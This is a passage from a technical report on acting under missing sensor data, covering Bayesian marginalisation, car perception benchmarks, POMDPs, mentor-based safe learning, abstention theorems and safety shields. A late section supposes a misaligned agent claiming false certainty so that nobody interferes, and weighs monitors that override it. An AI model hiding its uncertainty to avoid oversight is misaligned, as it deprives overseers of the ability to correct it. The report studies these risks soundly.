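- obstacle and radar report: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- no obstacle and radar report: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The probability of an obstacle is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%.

Leaving the camera out gives the same result as marginalisation, which means averaging over everything the camera might have reported. Given the radar's report, a working camera would have had a 45% chance of reporting an obstacle, which would have raised the probability of an obstacle to 94%. It would have had a 55% chance of reporting nothing, which would have lowered that probability to 8.6%. The weighted average, 0.45 × 94% + 0.55 × 8.6%, is again 47%.

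Software that stores a zero both when the camera detects nothing and when the camera is blind treats a blind camera as one that detected nothing. It multiplies in the camera's 10% chance of missing an obstacle and its 95% chance of correctly reporting none, and calculates the probability of an obstacle as 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0855), or 8.6%. This is less than a fifth of the earlier probability, although the sensors have supplied the same information.

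If the camera's blindness is informative, the calculation should include the probability of blindness with and without an obstacle. Headlights might blind the camera in 8% of cases with an obstacle and 2% of cases without one. For the lorry that shades the lens, the figures might be 1% and 2%.

| How the system treats the blind camera | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|
| As a report that nothing is there | 8.6% |
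| As evidence against an obstacle (shaded lens) | 31% |
| As missing at random | 47% |
| As evidence for an obstacle (headlights) | 78% |

### Filling in, averaging and training with gaps

Imputation is the statistical term for filling in a missing value. Filling in the most likely value fails in the example above. Even given the radar's report, the camera was slightly more likely to report "nothing there" than an obstacle, so the system would fill in "nothing there" and arrive at 8.6% again.

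Replacing a missing value with a single estimate works when the rest of the data nearly determine it, as when one thermometer reading is lost between readings of 14.1 and 14.2 degrees. It also gives the right average prediction when the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs and the estimate is the average of the missing value given everything observed. It goes wrong when the plausible values are far apart. A cyclist who disappears behind a lorry may come out on the left or the right, but the average of the two positions is in the middle, where the cyclist will not appear. Even a good estimate can cause errors if later steps treat it as a measurement and ignore its uncertainty.

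Marginalisation keeps that uncertainty:

p(y | x_o) = Σ p(y | x_o, x_m) · p(x_m | x_o), summed over all possible values of x_m.

This method is right when values are missing at random and the developers have a good model of how the parts of the input are related. When the gaps are informative, the model must also include the probability of a gap, as in the headlights calculation. A missing patch of an image has too many possible values to compute a prediction for each, so systems often draw a few plausible patches and average the predictions for them.

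Developers can also delete parts of the training inputs, mark the gaps and train a network to predict the correct answer from what remains. A network that learns this well approximates p(y | x_o) directly, so nobody has to model the missing parts. This suits large inputs with few patterns of failure, such as those from a car with three sensors, which has seven combinations with at least one sensor working. If the deletions are random, the network learns to treat gaps as uninformative, so it could learn the headlights case only from real examples of blinded cameras. It may also do badly on patterns of gaps that never occurred in training.

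### Sum-product networks

Most neural networks that model whole inputs cannot marginalise exactly. Sum-product networks can, and the camera and radar calculation is a very small one:

0.1 × (camera factor) × (radar factor) + 0.9 × (camera factor) × (radar factor)

The factors in the first term are the probabilities of the reports if there is an obstacle, and those in the second are their probabilities if there isn't. The network marginalises over the camera by replacing both camera factors with 1.

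Larger networks stack many layers of such sums and products. A product may combine only parts that share no variables, and a sum may mix only distributions over the same variables. These rules make it possible to marginalise over any set of inputs in one pass through the network.

Earlier algorithms built the structure from data. According to the survey *Sum-product networks* (2020), *LearnSPN* creates a product where it finds roughly independent groups of variables, and otherwise creates a sum over clusters of similar examples. In *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks* (2018), Peharz, Trapp and colleagues instead chose the structure at random and trained the weights as in an ordinary neural network. Their networks classified 98.2% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.3% for ordinary networks that also did not use the pixels' positions.

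The training minimised

λ · (classification error) + (1 − λ) · (misfit to the whole distribution),

where cross-entropy measures the first term and the negative log-likelihood of the data measures the second. With λ = 1 the network learns only to classify. With smaller values it also learns how the pixels vary together.

Peharz and colleagues then deleted random pixels from the test images. With λ = 0.2, the network's accuracy was 97.6% on whole images and fell slowly as more pixels were removed. Once more than 60% were missing, it did far better than an ordinary network. With λ = 1, it was about as fragile as an ordinary network. Averaging exactly therefore helps only if the distribution being averaged over resembles the data.

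The same calculation can flag unfamiliar inputs. In the camera and radar example, the two terms add up to 0.17, the probability of the radar report. Dividing one term by the total gives the answer, while an unusually low total suggests the input is unfamiliar. The network trained on digits gave clearly lower totals to photographed house numbers. A comparable quantity from an ordinary network did not separate the two sets well.

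It also gave lower totals to handwritten digits from another collection, though it might still have classified them correctly. Density scores have failed on other pairs of image collections too. A threshold set for whole images does not work for partial ones, because each missing pixel removes a factor from the products.

The test with missing pixels favoured the method. The researchers deleted pixels independently of one another, so the pixels were missing at random by design. Many of a missing pixel's neighbours usually survived, whereas mud on a lens hides one solid block. The networks also ran about ten times slower than ordinary ones of similar size, which Peharz and colleagues attributed to their simple implementation.

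### A jammed wind gauge

A broken instrument may keep sending values. In the weather example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the reports read "no wind" because the anemometer (wind gauge) has jammed. Somebody checks the agent's answers against observations from a different station. If the developers compared the answers with the reports themselves, the agent would get full marks for repeating "no wind".

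The paper's robustly capable agent, one whose policy is optimal under any shift, falls back on its prior probability of wind or on what the other measurements imply. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that 30% of days are windy, and that it rains heavily on 60% of windy days and 20% of calm ones. A jammed gauge shows "no wind" whatever the weather, so its reading has probability 1 in both cases and drops out, just as the blind camera did. The probability of wind is then

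- with heavy rain: 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 56%
- without heavy rain: 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 18%

If the agent has to give a single answer, it should say "windy" on the wet day and "no wind" on the dry one. A naive agent that copies the report would also say "no wind" on the dry day, so only their answers on the wet day show which agent accounts for the fault.

An agent can sometimes infer the fault without being told about it. Suppose a working gauge is always right, the weather varies independently from day to day, and the prior probability that the gauge has jammed is 1%. After ten reports of "no wind" in a row, the probability of a jam is 26%, since a working gauge would produce such a run only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). After twenty, it is 93%. Real calm spells last for days, so a careful agent would need a longer run.

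### Tracking an object that is out of view

If a parked van hides a pedestrian from a camera, part of the camera's input is missing, but earlier images still show that someone was there. The Bayes filter is the standard way to keep using that information. It maintains a belief state b, the probabilities of the possible states of the world given everything observed so far.

After each action a and observation o, the filter updates the belief in three steps, which Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, write out as follows:

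1. Predict. Use the known dynamics to move the belief forward in time: predicted(s′) = Σ_s T(s, a, s′) · b(s), where T is the chance of moving from state s to state s′.
2. Weight. Multiply each predicted probability by Z(o | s′), the chance of the observation o if the true state is s′.
3. Normalise. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

If there is no observation, and its absence is uninformative, the filter skips the second and third steps.

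In an invented example, each second a pedestrian behind the van has an 80% chance of staying there, a 10% chance of stepping into the road, and a 10% chance of walking away out of sight. For simplicity, nobody who moves from behind the van comes back or changes course. A working camera reports a pedestrian in the road 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there is not. The table compares a working camera that keeps reporting an empty road with one blinded by glare.

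| | Behind the van | In the road | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working camera, after 1 second | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| Working camera, after 5 seconds | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| Blind camera, after 1 second | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Blind camera, after 5 seconds | 33% | 34% | 34% |

A system that stopped tracking the pedestrian as soon as the van hid them would miss the danger in every row. Treating the blind camera as if it showed an empty road is also a serious mistake, because the system would then estimate the chance that someone is in the road after five seconds at about 1%, when it should be 34%.

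The filter's estimates are only as accurate as T and Z. The calculation for the working camera treats each second's report as independent evidence, but a camera that misses someone in dark clothes will probably miss them again a second later. The true chance of a person in the road would then be above 1%.

Scarbro and Mangal address a different weakness: developers have to estimate Z from limited labelled data. They replace each probability in Z with a range, and make the ranges wide enough that, with a chosen confidence, they all contain the true values at once. The filter then produces a set of beliefs. If the camera might miss between 10% and 40% of pedestrians in the road, the chance that one is there after the first second lies between 1.2% and 4.5%. Calculating the exact set is usually intractable, so they compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. Even this was too slow for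 their largest models.

### Removing a camera or lidar

Recent tests of car perception show how much these methods recover. Most use nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most objects of each type with few false detections.

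Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, removed either the lidar or all the cameras. Their main test case was BEVFusion-MIT, a detector that combines camera images and lidar data in a shared bird's-eye view.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| The same, trained with sensors removed | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
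| The same, with the Grace-BEV additions | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

A detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on cameras alone reached 32.6, so the images were still useful. BEVFusion-MIT scored zero with the same images because it had learned to combine them with lidar data, which were now missing.

Training with parts removed can also do harm. In the second row, it raised the score without lidar by 12 points, but lowered the score with both sensors by about 11 and the score without cameras by 12. Grace-BEV avoids this loss by training in stages. The network first learns to detect objects from cameras alone, then to combine two bird's-eye views of the images, one that uses lidar distances and one that doesn't. Throughout the later stages, a quarter of the training examples have no lidar and another quarter have no camera images. When Zhang and colleagues left the examples without lidar out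 of these stages, the score without lidar fell from 32.8 to 5.2.

The network sets the balance between the two views from the lidar data alone, so with no lidar the balance should be the same for every image. Its average was about 0.49, so it is puzzling that fixing it at 0.5 lowered the score from 32.8 to 24.1. The overall gain also appears with two other detectors, but the paper's explanation of how the balance produces that gain may be incomplete.

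Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, found nearly the same collapse in BEVFusion, which scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.4 with lidar only and 1.1 with cameras only. Their version averages the two sensors' features when both work, and passes on one sensor's features unchanged when the other is missing. After training on all three combinations, it scored 67.4 with both sensors, 64.5 with lidar only and 20.0 with cameras only. UniBEV, an earlier design, scored higher with cameras only (35) but lower with both (64.2).

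Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Without lidar, the detector CMT scores 37.8 in Zhang and colleagues' paper but 0.26 in *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026). *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) warns that published tests differ in how they damage the data, how severely, and which trained version of a detector they use. The meaning of "missing" also varies. According to *CrossRay3D* (2025), the detector SparseFusion cannot work when either sensor is completely unavailable, yet Zhang and colleagues report a score of 57.8 for it without cameras, presumably because they supplied blank images.

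*ModalPatch* is based on the idea behind the Bayes filter. Without changing the detector, it predicts a missing sensor's features from the last six frames, estimates how uncertain the prediction is at each location, and gives the uncertain parts less weight. Li, Ma and Li dropped each sensor independently, so at a drop rate of 30% both were missing 9% of the time. At that rate, CMT's score fell from 70.1 to 42.9 when zeros replaced the missing data, and the predicted features raised it to 58.8. At a drop rate of 50%, they raised it from 27.2 to 44.2. Most of that gain came from the predictions, and weighting by uncertainty added only about one point.

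This method suits short, random gaps. If a sensor drops 50% of its frames, each independently of the others, it will miss six in a row less than 2% of the time, so a recent real observation is nearly always available. But a camera facing the sun may capture nothing useful for minutes. Predictions during that time would have to be based on earlier predictions, and should get steadily worse.

Which sensor matters most depends on the weather. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, trained one network on all seven combinations of camera, lidar and radar, using data from drives in rain, fog and snow. The table gives the network's average precision for cars.

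| Sensors | All weather | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and radar | 79.3 | 65.8 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.3 | 65.4 |
| Camera and lidar | 76.4 | 57.1 |
| Camera and radar | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| Lidar only | 73.0 | 54.5 |
| Radar only | 47.3 | 56.5 |
| All three, lidar damaged | 58.9 | 58.2 |

Over all conditions, removing the radar lowers performance by only 3 points, while removing the lidar lowers it by 27. In heavy snow, removing either one lowers it by about 9. A developer who tested only in good weather might conclude that the radar was hardly worth its price. A damaged camera lowers performance by under 2 points, but a damaged lidar lowers it by 20, so Paek and Kong's statement that performance stays nearly optimal with damaged sensors is true of the camera but not the lidar.

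Failures in two sensors can do far more harm together than either does alone. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors under 16 kinds of damage. Losing either camera views or some lidar echoes had little effect, but losing both had a large one. The detector with the best score on clean data kept 62% of that score on average, while CMT, which started slightly lower, kept 67%. In the heaviest simulated snow, which degraded both sensors, Zhang and colleagues' additions raised BEVFusion-MIT's score only from 0.5 to 2.5, because there was little usable data left from either sensor.

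In most of these tests, the researchers removed the data cleanly. A dirty or failing sensor may instead send plausible values, and the system must recognise the fault before it can average over the sensor's possible readings. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) aims to estimate how degraded a camera's or radar's data are, which its authors believed nobody had done for 3D camera and radar data from vehicles.

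## Choosing actions under the uncertainty that remains

The car in the earlier example estimates a 47% probability of an obstacle when its camera is blind and its radar indicates one, but it must still choose an action. The best action depends on how bad each possible mistake would be and on whether the car can learn more before it commits.

### Partially observable Markov decision processes

The standard model for such choices is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has six parts:

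- a set of states s, such as "obstacle ahead" and "road clear"
- a set of actions a
- a set of observations o
- T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′
- Z(o | s), the chance of observation o in state s
- c(s, a), the cost of action a in state s.

The agent never sees the state itself. It uses the Bayes filter to turn its observations into a belief b, and chooses its action from that belief. The lowest expected cost from belief b onwards is

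V(b) = min over a of [ Σ_s b(s) · c(s, a) + Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. The first sum is the expected cost of the action itself, and the second is the expected cost of everything that follows. An action that produces useful information lowers the second sum, so the formula values information only as far as it leads to cheaper decisions later.

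### Driving on, stopping or slowing to look

Suppose that a collision has a loss of 100, stopping a loss of 10, and slowing down to look a loss of 2, and that looking always reveals whether there is an obstacle in time for the car to stop. If the probability of an obstacle is p, driving on has an expected loss of 100p. Looking first has an expected loss of 2 + 10p, because the car then stops only if there is an obstacle.

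| Probability of an obstacle | Drive on | Stop | Slow to look, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 47 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 8.6% | 8.6 | 10 | 2.9 |

The 8.6% came from software that treated a blind camera as one that had detected nothing. If that software could only drive on or stop, it would drive on, at a true expected cost of 47. Adding the option to slow down and look would change its choice to looking and reduce the true expected cost to 6.7. Having this option protects the car against a badly wrong estimate, as long as the sensor it uses to look works. With these costs, looking is the best choice whenever p is between 2.2% and 80%.

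Slowing down to look may not be worthwhile if the look is unreliable. If slowing down only restored the camera to its usual rates of 10% missed obstacles and 5% false alarms, the expected cost of doing so at a 47% probability of an obstacle would be 11.2, and the car should stop instead. With the same rate of false alarms, the look would have to miss fewer than about 7% of obstacles to be worthwhile.

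An observation can also change the belief without changing the best action, and then it is worth nothing. If a sensor could only move the probability from 47% to 30% or 64%, a car choosing between driving on and stopping would stop in both cases. *Gather or Act?* (2026) describes this in incident response for industrial systems, where the responder may not know whether a communication link or a module has failed. When observing was the best choice in these ambiguous cases, the best observation was nearly always to trace the suspect link (94% of such decisions under natural conditions and 97% under stress). Escalating the incident or sending someone to check the equipment was never best. Both produced information, but the policy for the next step did not use it. A policy that did could have made them worthwhile.

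The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) lists what an agent should consider before it acts, observes or asks: the time and other resources another observation would take, the chance that it will settle the question, how reversible the action is, and the harm if the decision is wrong. Simpler rules leave most of this out. *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (2026) defines three policies for an agent that meets something that could be food or a predator. The "blind" policy acts on the likelier label, the "skeptical" policy avoids the object unless it is confident enough that it is food, and the "verify" policy gets a better observation when neither label is probable enough. The "verify" policy resembles slowing to look, but it uses the same confidence threshold for both labels. With a threshold of 80%, the car could drive on with a 20% chance of an obstacle,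 although the limit from the figures above is only 2.2%.

### Not knowing which environment one is in

The car in this example knows T, Z and the costs. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know how that environment behaves, even if all its sensors work. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) treats how the environment behaves as one more thing the agent cannot observe.

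In one thought experiment, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on maps. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows. The new map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has not seen enough maps to interpret it reliably.

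The general argument has five steps:

1. The agent trains in a limited number of situations, which provide evidence D.
2. Several different environments M fit that evidence. Bayes's rule gives each one a probability P(M | D).
3. In use, the agent is in one of these environments but cannot observe which. The full state is therefore the pair (M, s), of which the agent sees only s.
4. The environment stays the same for the whole episode, so the result of each action is evidence about which one it is.
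5. The agent therefore faces a POMDP, even if it can see everything in front of it. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP.

They prove that a policy's expected performance in this POMDP equals its expected performance once deployed, provided that the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior. The equality no longer holds if distributional shift puts the agent in a kind of environment to which the prior gave no probability.

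A guessing game shows how the best behaviour changes. An agent guesses the object in a picture until it is right, and loses one point for each wrong guess. It assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three labels.

| Strategy | Expected number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest label | 8 if the game stops after 20 guesses, otherwise unlimited |
| Guess at random with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 2 |
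| Guess at random with the best fixed probabilities | 1.7 |
| Try the labels in order of probability and drop each one that fails | 0.5 |

The first and last strategies make the same first guess, so they are equally likely to get it right. If it is wrong, the first agent repeats the mistake forever, while the last needs at most two more guesses. An agent without memory cannot eliminate labels, so it does better to guess at random. It does best when it chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of that label's original probability, which here gives 47.3%, 33.4% and 19.3%.

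Ghosh and colleagues ran this game with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to repeat one label for each picture. On new pictures it did worse than both a version that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked by elimination, although all three had done equally well in training.

LEEP, a method built for harder tasks, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action to which at least one of the four assigns a high probability. In tests on four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard training method, in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO got worse on new mazes as training went on and ended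 below the random policy it had started from, while LEEP did not decline in this way.

An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, but by less than LEEP did, so only part of the gain came from having four policies. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so this was more a test of limited experience than of distributional shift. LEEP's policies also have no memory, so they can benefit from well-chosen randomness but can't rule out actions that have already failed. Ghosh and colleagues describe four policies as a crude approximation to all the environments that fit the evidence.

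Their analysis also explains why standard training may never teach an agent to gather information before it acts. The best policy under uncertainty can consist of actions that are not optimal in any single environment. A robot that can read the zoo's map has no reason to look through windows, and a driver who already knows whether the road is clear has no reason to slow down and look. An agent that learns only from the best action in each fully known case will therefore not learn to do either.

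### Caution that cuts off information

*Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes between agents that learn passively from whatever data their task produces and agents that seek out informative observations. Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, argue that passive caution can leave an agent stuck. In their example, a wheeled robot with a loose wheel drifts off course. It cannot tell whether it has misjudged its position or its wheels no longer respond as expected, because it needs to know where it is to work out how it moves, and vice versa. Driving more slowly would reduce the damage but might never reveal the fault. Banerjee and Goan want the robot to stop pursuing its goal and make test movements that would show which wheel is loose.

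In tests of how such problems combine, hiding some of a simulated two-legged walker's sensors reduced its performance by 19% in one setting, and changing its dynamics reduced it by 27%. Both changes together reduced it by 77%, compared with 46% if the two losses had simply added up. This was one of the severe cases, as only about 13% of the 120 configurations showed a meaningful extra loss from the combination. The share was higher, about 23%, among configurations in which the walker's actions took effect late.

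Their proposed agent would maximise

task reward + α · (information gained about the dynamics) − λ · (risk)

with a larger α when uncertainty about position and uncertainty about the dynamics are closely linked. An exact POMDP solution would need no such bonus, since it already accounts for the later benefits of information, but exact solutions are out of reach for nearly all realistic problems.

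The experiments show that combined faults can be unusually harmful, but Banerjee and Goan have not tested whether a walker that probes its own dynamics would fall less often. Their measure of the link between the two uncertainties is too hard to compute exactly, so they use the sum of the two instead, which can be large even when they are unrelated. Part of that sum comes from the number of hidden sensors and the length of the delay, which the researchers set themselves but a robot in use would have to work out.

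Testing a wheel is also a mild experiment. Plaut uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show what happens when an experiment may be irreversible. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0. The agent can't tell them apart without trying one, and by then it can't switch to the other. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result here without some further assumption.

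Most theories of learning avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error. Others assume that the agent has some knowledge in advance. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), earlier results of this kind assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy, can observe safety costs and gets regular resets. Two recent theorems instead let the agent ask a mentor or decline to act.

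### Learning with a mentor

Asking for help fits into the same loss calculation as looking. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats abstention as an action and scores it either with a fixed penalty or by the result of the person's decision. In the car example, if a remote operator always judged correctly and each request carried a penalty of 5, asking at 47% would have an expected loss of 5 + 4.7 = 9.7, slightly better than stopping but worse than slowing to look.

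Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and can ask a mentor for the right action at any step. The algorithm at the core of their proof repeats four steps:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier state in which the mentor demonstrated that action.
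3. If the distance to that state is at most ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and remembers the example.

The method depends on an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor's action was safe in one state, using it in a state at distance d may increase the chance of a catastrophe by at most L · d, where L is a constant. Since the agent uses old examples only within a distance of ε, the extra danger over the whole run is at most

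L · ε · (number of mistakes by the ordinary algorithm).

A low average error rate would not be enough for safety, because an agent that makes a fatal error once in a thousand steps would still make a thousand of them over a million steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore choose ε so that the total extra danger, and not just the average, tends to zero as the number of steps T grows. They prove that an algorithm with this guarantee also earns almost as much reward as the mentor. Both the shortfall in reward and the number of requests grow more slowly than T, so per step both tend to zero.

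How quickly requests become rarer depends on n, the number of quantities that describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on the number of requests over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 requests if n is 1, or 3% of the steps, and about 530,000 if n is 10, or 53%. For a robot that needs hundreds of numbers to describe its surroundings, the formula gives almost no assurance that requests would become rare, although the robot might ask less often in practice.

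The theorem also requires that the agent can measure similarity perfectly and that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple family. Measuring similarity perfectly is a demanding requirement, since the distance scores in CoinRun detected the moved coin no better than random requests did. Plaut calls this requirement unrealistic and does not intend the algorithm for practical use. He still sees the theorem as support for the general approach of following a standard algorithm and asking when a situation is unfamiliar. The agent is also only as safe as its mentor, because the theorem compares its results with the mentor's rather than with the best possible results.

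### Learning without a mentor

If no mentor is available, an agent can decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that already has a policy for familiar conditions. At each step it sees an input and either commits to this policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while committing gives at most 1 but can cause a loss of any size.

An agent that abstains doesn't learn what would have happened if it had committed. If it always abstains, it may refuse harmless tasks for ever, so it has to take some risks to learn. But Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent's expected loss can be infinite if it commits on its first input, however unfamiliar, and very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee to do well if all the inputs are extremely unfamiliar, because the agent has no safe place to start learning.

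Their algorithm works between these extremes. It measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from one fully familiar point, and divides the space around that point into small cells. Beyond a distance of ln T, where T is again the number of steps, the agent always abstains. Within that distance it commits by default, and abstains only in cells where its results already show that committing is harmful.

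For inputs from any fixed distribution, the average shortfall from the best possible choices tends to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The proof requires the reward to change by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, so that a nearby input can't cause a sudden disaster. The agent may accept a single loss of roughly L ln T, which is about 14L over a million steps. Such a loss counts as recoverable under the theorem because a long enough run can make up for it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the theorem does not cover errors that later success can't repair, such as destroying a robot.

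The table shows how the assumptions of the two theorems differ.

| | With a mentor | Without a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do when unsure | Ask, and copy the answer | Abstain, which is always safe |
| Standard of comparison | The mentor's results | The best choice for each input |
| What similar states share | Actions that are safe | Rewards for committing |
| Where inputs come from | They can depend on the agent's earlier actions | One fixed distribution, whatever the agent does |
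| What the agent must know | Distances to earlier states | Distance from the familiar point, L and the amount of noise |

The fourth row seriously restricts the second theorem. The theorem allows the deployment distribution to differ from the training distribution, but not to change during deployment. A robot's actions usually affect what it encounters next, and conditions may keep changing after deployment.

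### Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if it is too dangerous. If the agent knew the true state, the shield could use a list of the safe actions in each state. An agent with imperfect perception has only a belief about the true state. Scarbro and Mangal's method uses a set of beliefs instead, to allow for the limited data on how often the agent's perception fails. Their shield permits an action only if, under every belief in the set, the action has at least a probability β of being on the safe list for the true state.

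In the earlier parked-van example, the chance that a pedestrian was in the road after one second was between 1.2% and 4.5%. The shield would let the car drive on with β at 95%, because even the worst belief gives a 95.5% chance that the road is clear. It would block the car with β at 97%, even though the most favourable belief gives a 98.8% chance.

If the range of error rates is right, and each action on the safe list keeps the system safe with probability at least γ, then the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. With β at 95% and γ at 100%, this lower bound falls to 36% after 20 steps, though the actual probability may be much higher. If fog raises the camera's true error rate above the range that the developers estimated from their data, the guarantee no longer applies.

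Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four simulated tasks. Each run ended safely, in failure, or "stuck", meaning the shield blocked every action. The table gives results for an aircraft that taxis along a runway and a robot that avoids obstacles on a grid, with β set for the fewest failures.

| Task and shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
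| Taxiing, single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing, set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles, single belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacles, set of beliefs | 6% | 80% | 14% |

In the taxiing task, the shield that used only the latest observation had few failures because it blocked almost every action. A shield that kept a belief about the state was much more useful, and allowing for a set of beliefs reduced failures further. On the grid, though, this extra caution cut the share of runs that ended safely from 32% to 14%.

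The other two tasks showed where the method is unnecessary or impractical. When a robot balanced a pole, each observation nearly identified the state, and every shield kept 97–99% of runs safe at its best setting. In a task with limited fuel, the full method was too slow to run. A faster version, which tracked a sample of the possible beliefs, had no failures under ordinary errors in perception but got stuck in every run. With a low β, the simple shield based on the latest observation kept about 97% of runs safe in this task. It rarely failed, but a developer who could accept no failures would have had to choose a shield that usually got stuck.

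A shield cannot catch dangers that its list of safe actions does not account for. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a collision filter would not stop a robot from putting a soft toy on a hot stove. They propose one check that rejects unsuitable plans and makes the robot replan, and a second that filters its movements as a last resort. Both would be separate from the robot's main model, so that an error in the model does not disable them.

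### When stopping is dangerous

The cautious methods above usually rely on an action known to be safe, often stopping. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a collision. Scarbro and Mangal count stuck runs separately from failures, but an aircraft that gets stuck on a runway in use would be a hazard.

One reply is that stopping should carry a realistic penalty. If the penalty for stopping on the motorway is 60 instead of 10, then at a 47% chance of an obstacle, driving on has an expected penalty of 47 and is better than stopping. Slowing to look is better than both, at about 30 (2 + 0.47 × 60). If slowing is itself dangerous and has a penalty of 35 instead of 2, looking first comes to about 63, and driving on is the least bad choice. A POMDP handles all these cases in the same way, as long as the developers set the penalties correctly.

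Plaut replies that abstaining can mean following any fallback policy known to be safe, such as pulling over to the hard shoulder, rather than doing nothing. The policy need not achieve much. This is a good answer where developers know of such a policy, but a fallback policy can also fail under distributional shift, for example if roadworks have closed the hard shoulder. If every available action might be catastrophic, the theorem without a mentor does not apply, and the agent again faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

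### When there are too few people to ask

Answering even short requests for help can take many staff. If 10,000 delivery robots each asked for help once an hour and each answer took two minutes, about 333 people would have to be on duty at all times. Human answers may also come too late, which is why Plaut wants agents to act cautiously while they wait.

The mentor theorem shows that an agent's requests for help can become rare as it gains experience. But it covers a single agent over a long period, whereas a shift can affect a whole fleet at once. If the first snow of the winter made every robot ask ten times as often, the operator would need more than 3,000 people. Sharing answers should help, because one demonstration could serve every robot in a similar situation, although the theorem does not cover that arrangement.

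Plaut argues that developers should not deploy agents in high-stakes settings if people cannot at least partly supervise them. Plaut also expects commercial pressure to lead some developers to do so anyway, and gives this as a reason to study how agents can be cautious without outside help. An operator could also make the robots do less when the queue of requests grows, for instance by keeping them off untreated roads. Delays in answering requests then do less harm, but each robot also achieves less.

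### When the agent has a reason to hide its uncertainty

A misaligned agent might claim certainty so that nobody interferes. In response, Plaut proposes training the agent to stay unsure of its objective.

Suppose a robot could push a vase aside but would probably break it. Asking first would lower the robot's score on its objective by 1, and breaking the vase would lower it by 20 if the vase matters. If the robot assigns probability q to the vase mattering, asking is worthwhile when 20q is greater than 1, or when q is above 5%. The robot asks because it expects the answer to help it do better by its own objective. But a robot that is sure the vase does not matter has no reason to ask, and it would be honest in reporting no uncertainty.

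The argument therefore depends on whether the agent still has the right uncertainty after training. Plaut offers the mentor theorem as an example of such a design. In the part of the proof that deals with catastrophes, the agent never observes a reward and learns only from the mentor's demonstrations, so it has no rival objective to protect. The proof shows that such an agent is possible in theory, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

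Developers can also use a shield or a separate monitor, like those that Kim and colleagues recommend, to block an action regardless of the agent's reported confidence. The monitor then has to detect the danger from its own sensors and its own model of what is safe, and distributional shift can cause it to make errors too.

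## Perception in road vehicles when visibility is poor

A car at 60 mph travels about 100 metres before a driver can stop it, so there may be no time to correct an error in perception. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car's sensors detected a pedestrian early enough, but its software misjudged where she was going. In the Tesla crashes that the US road safety regulator is investigating, the cameras themselves had a poor view of the road.

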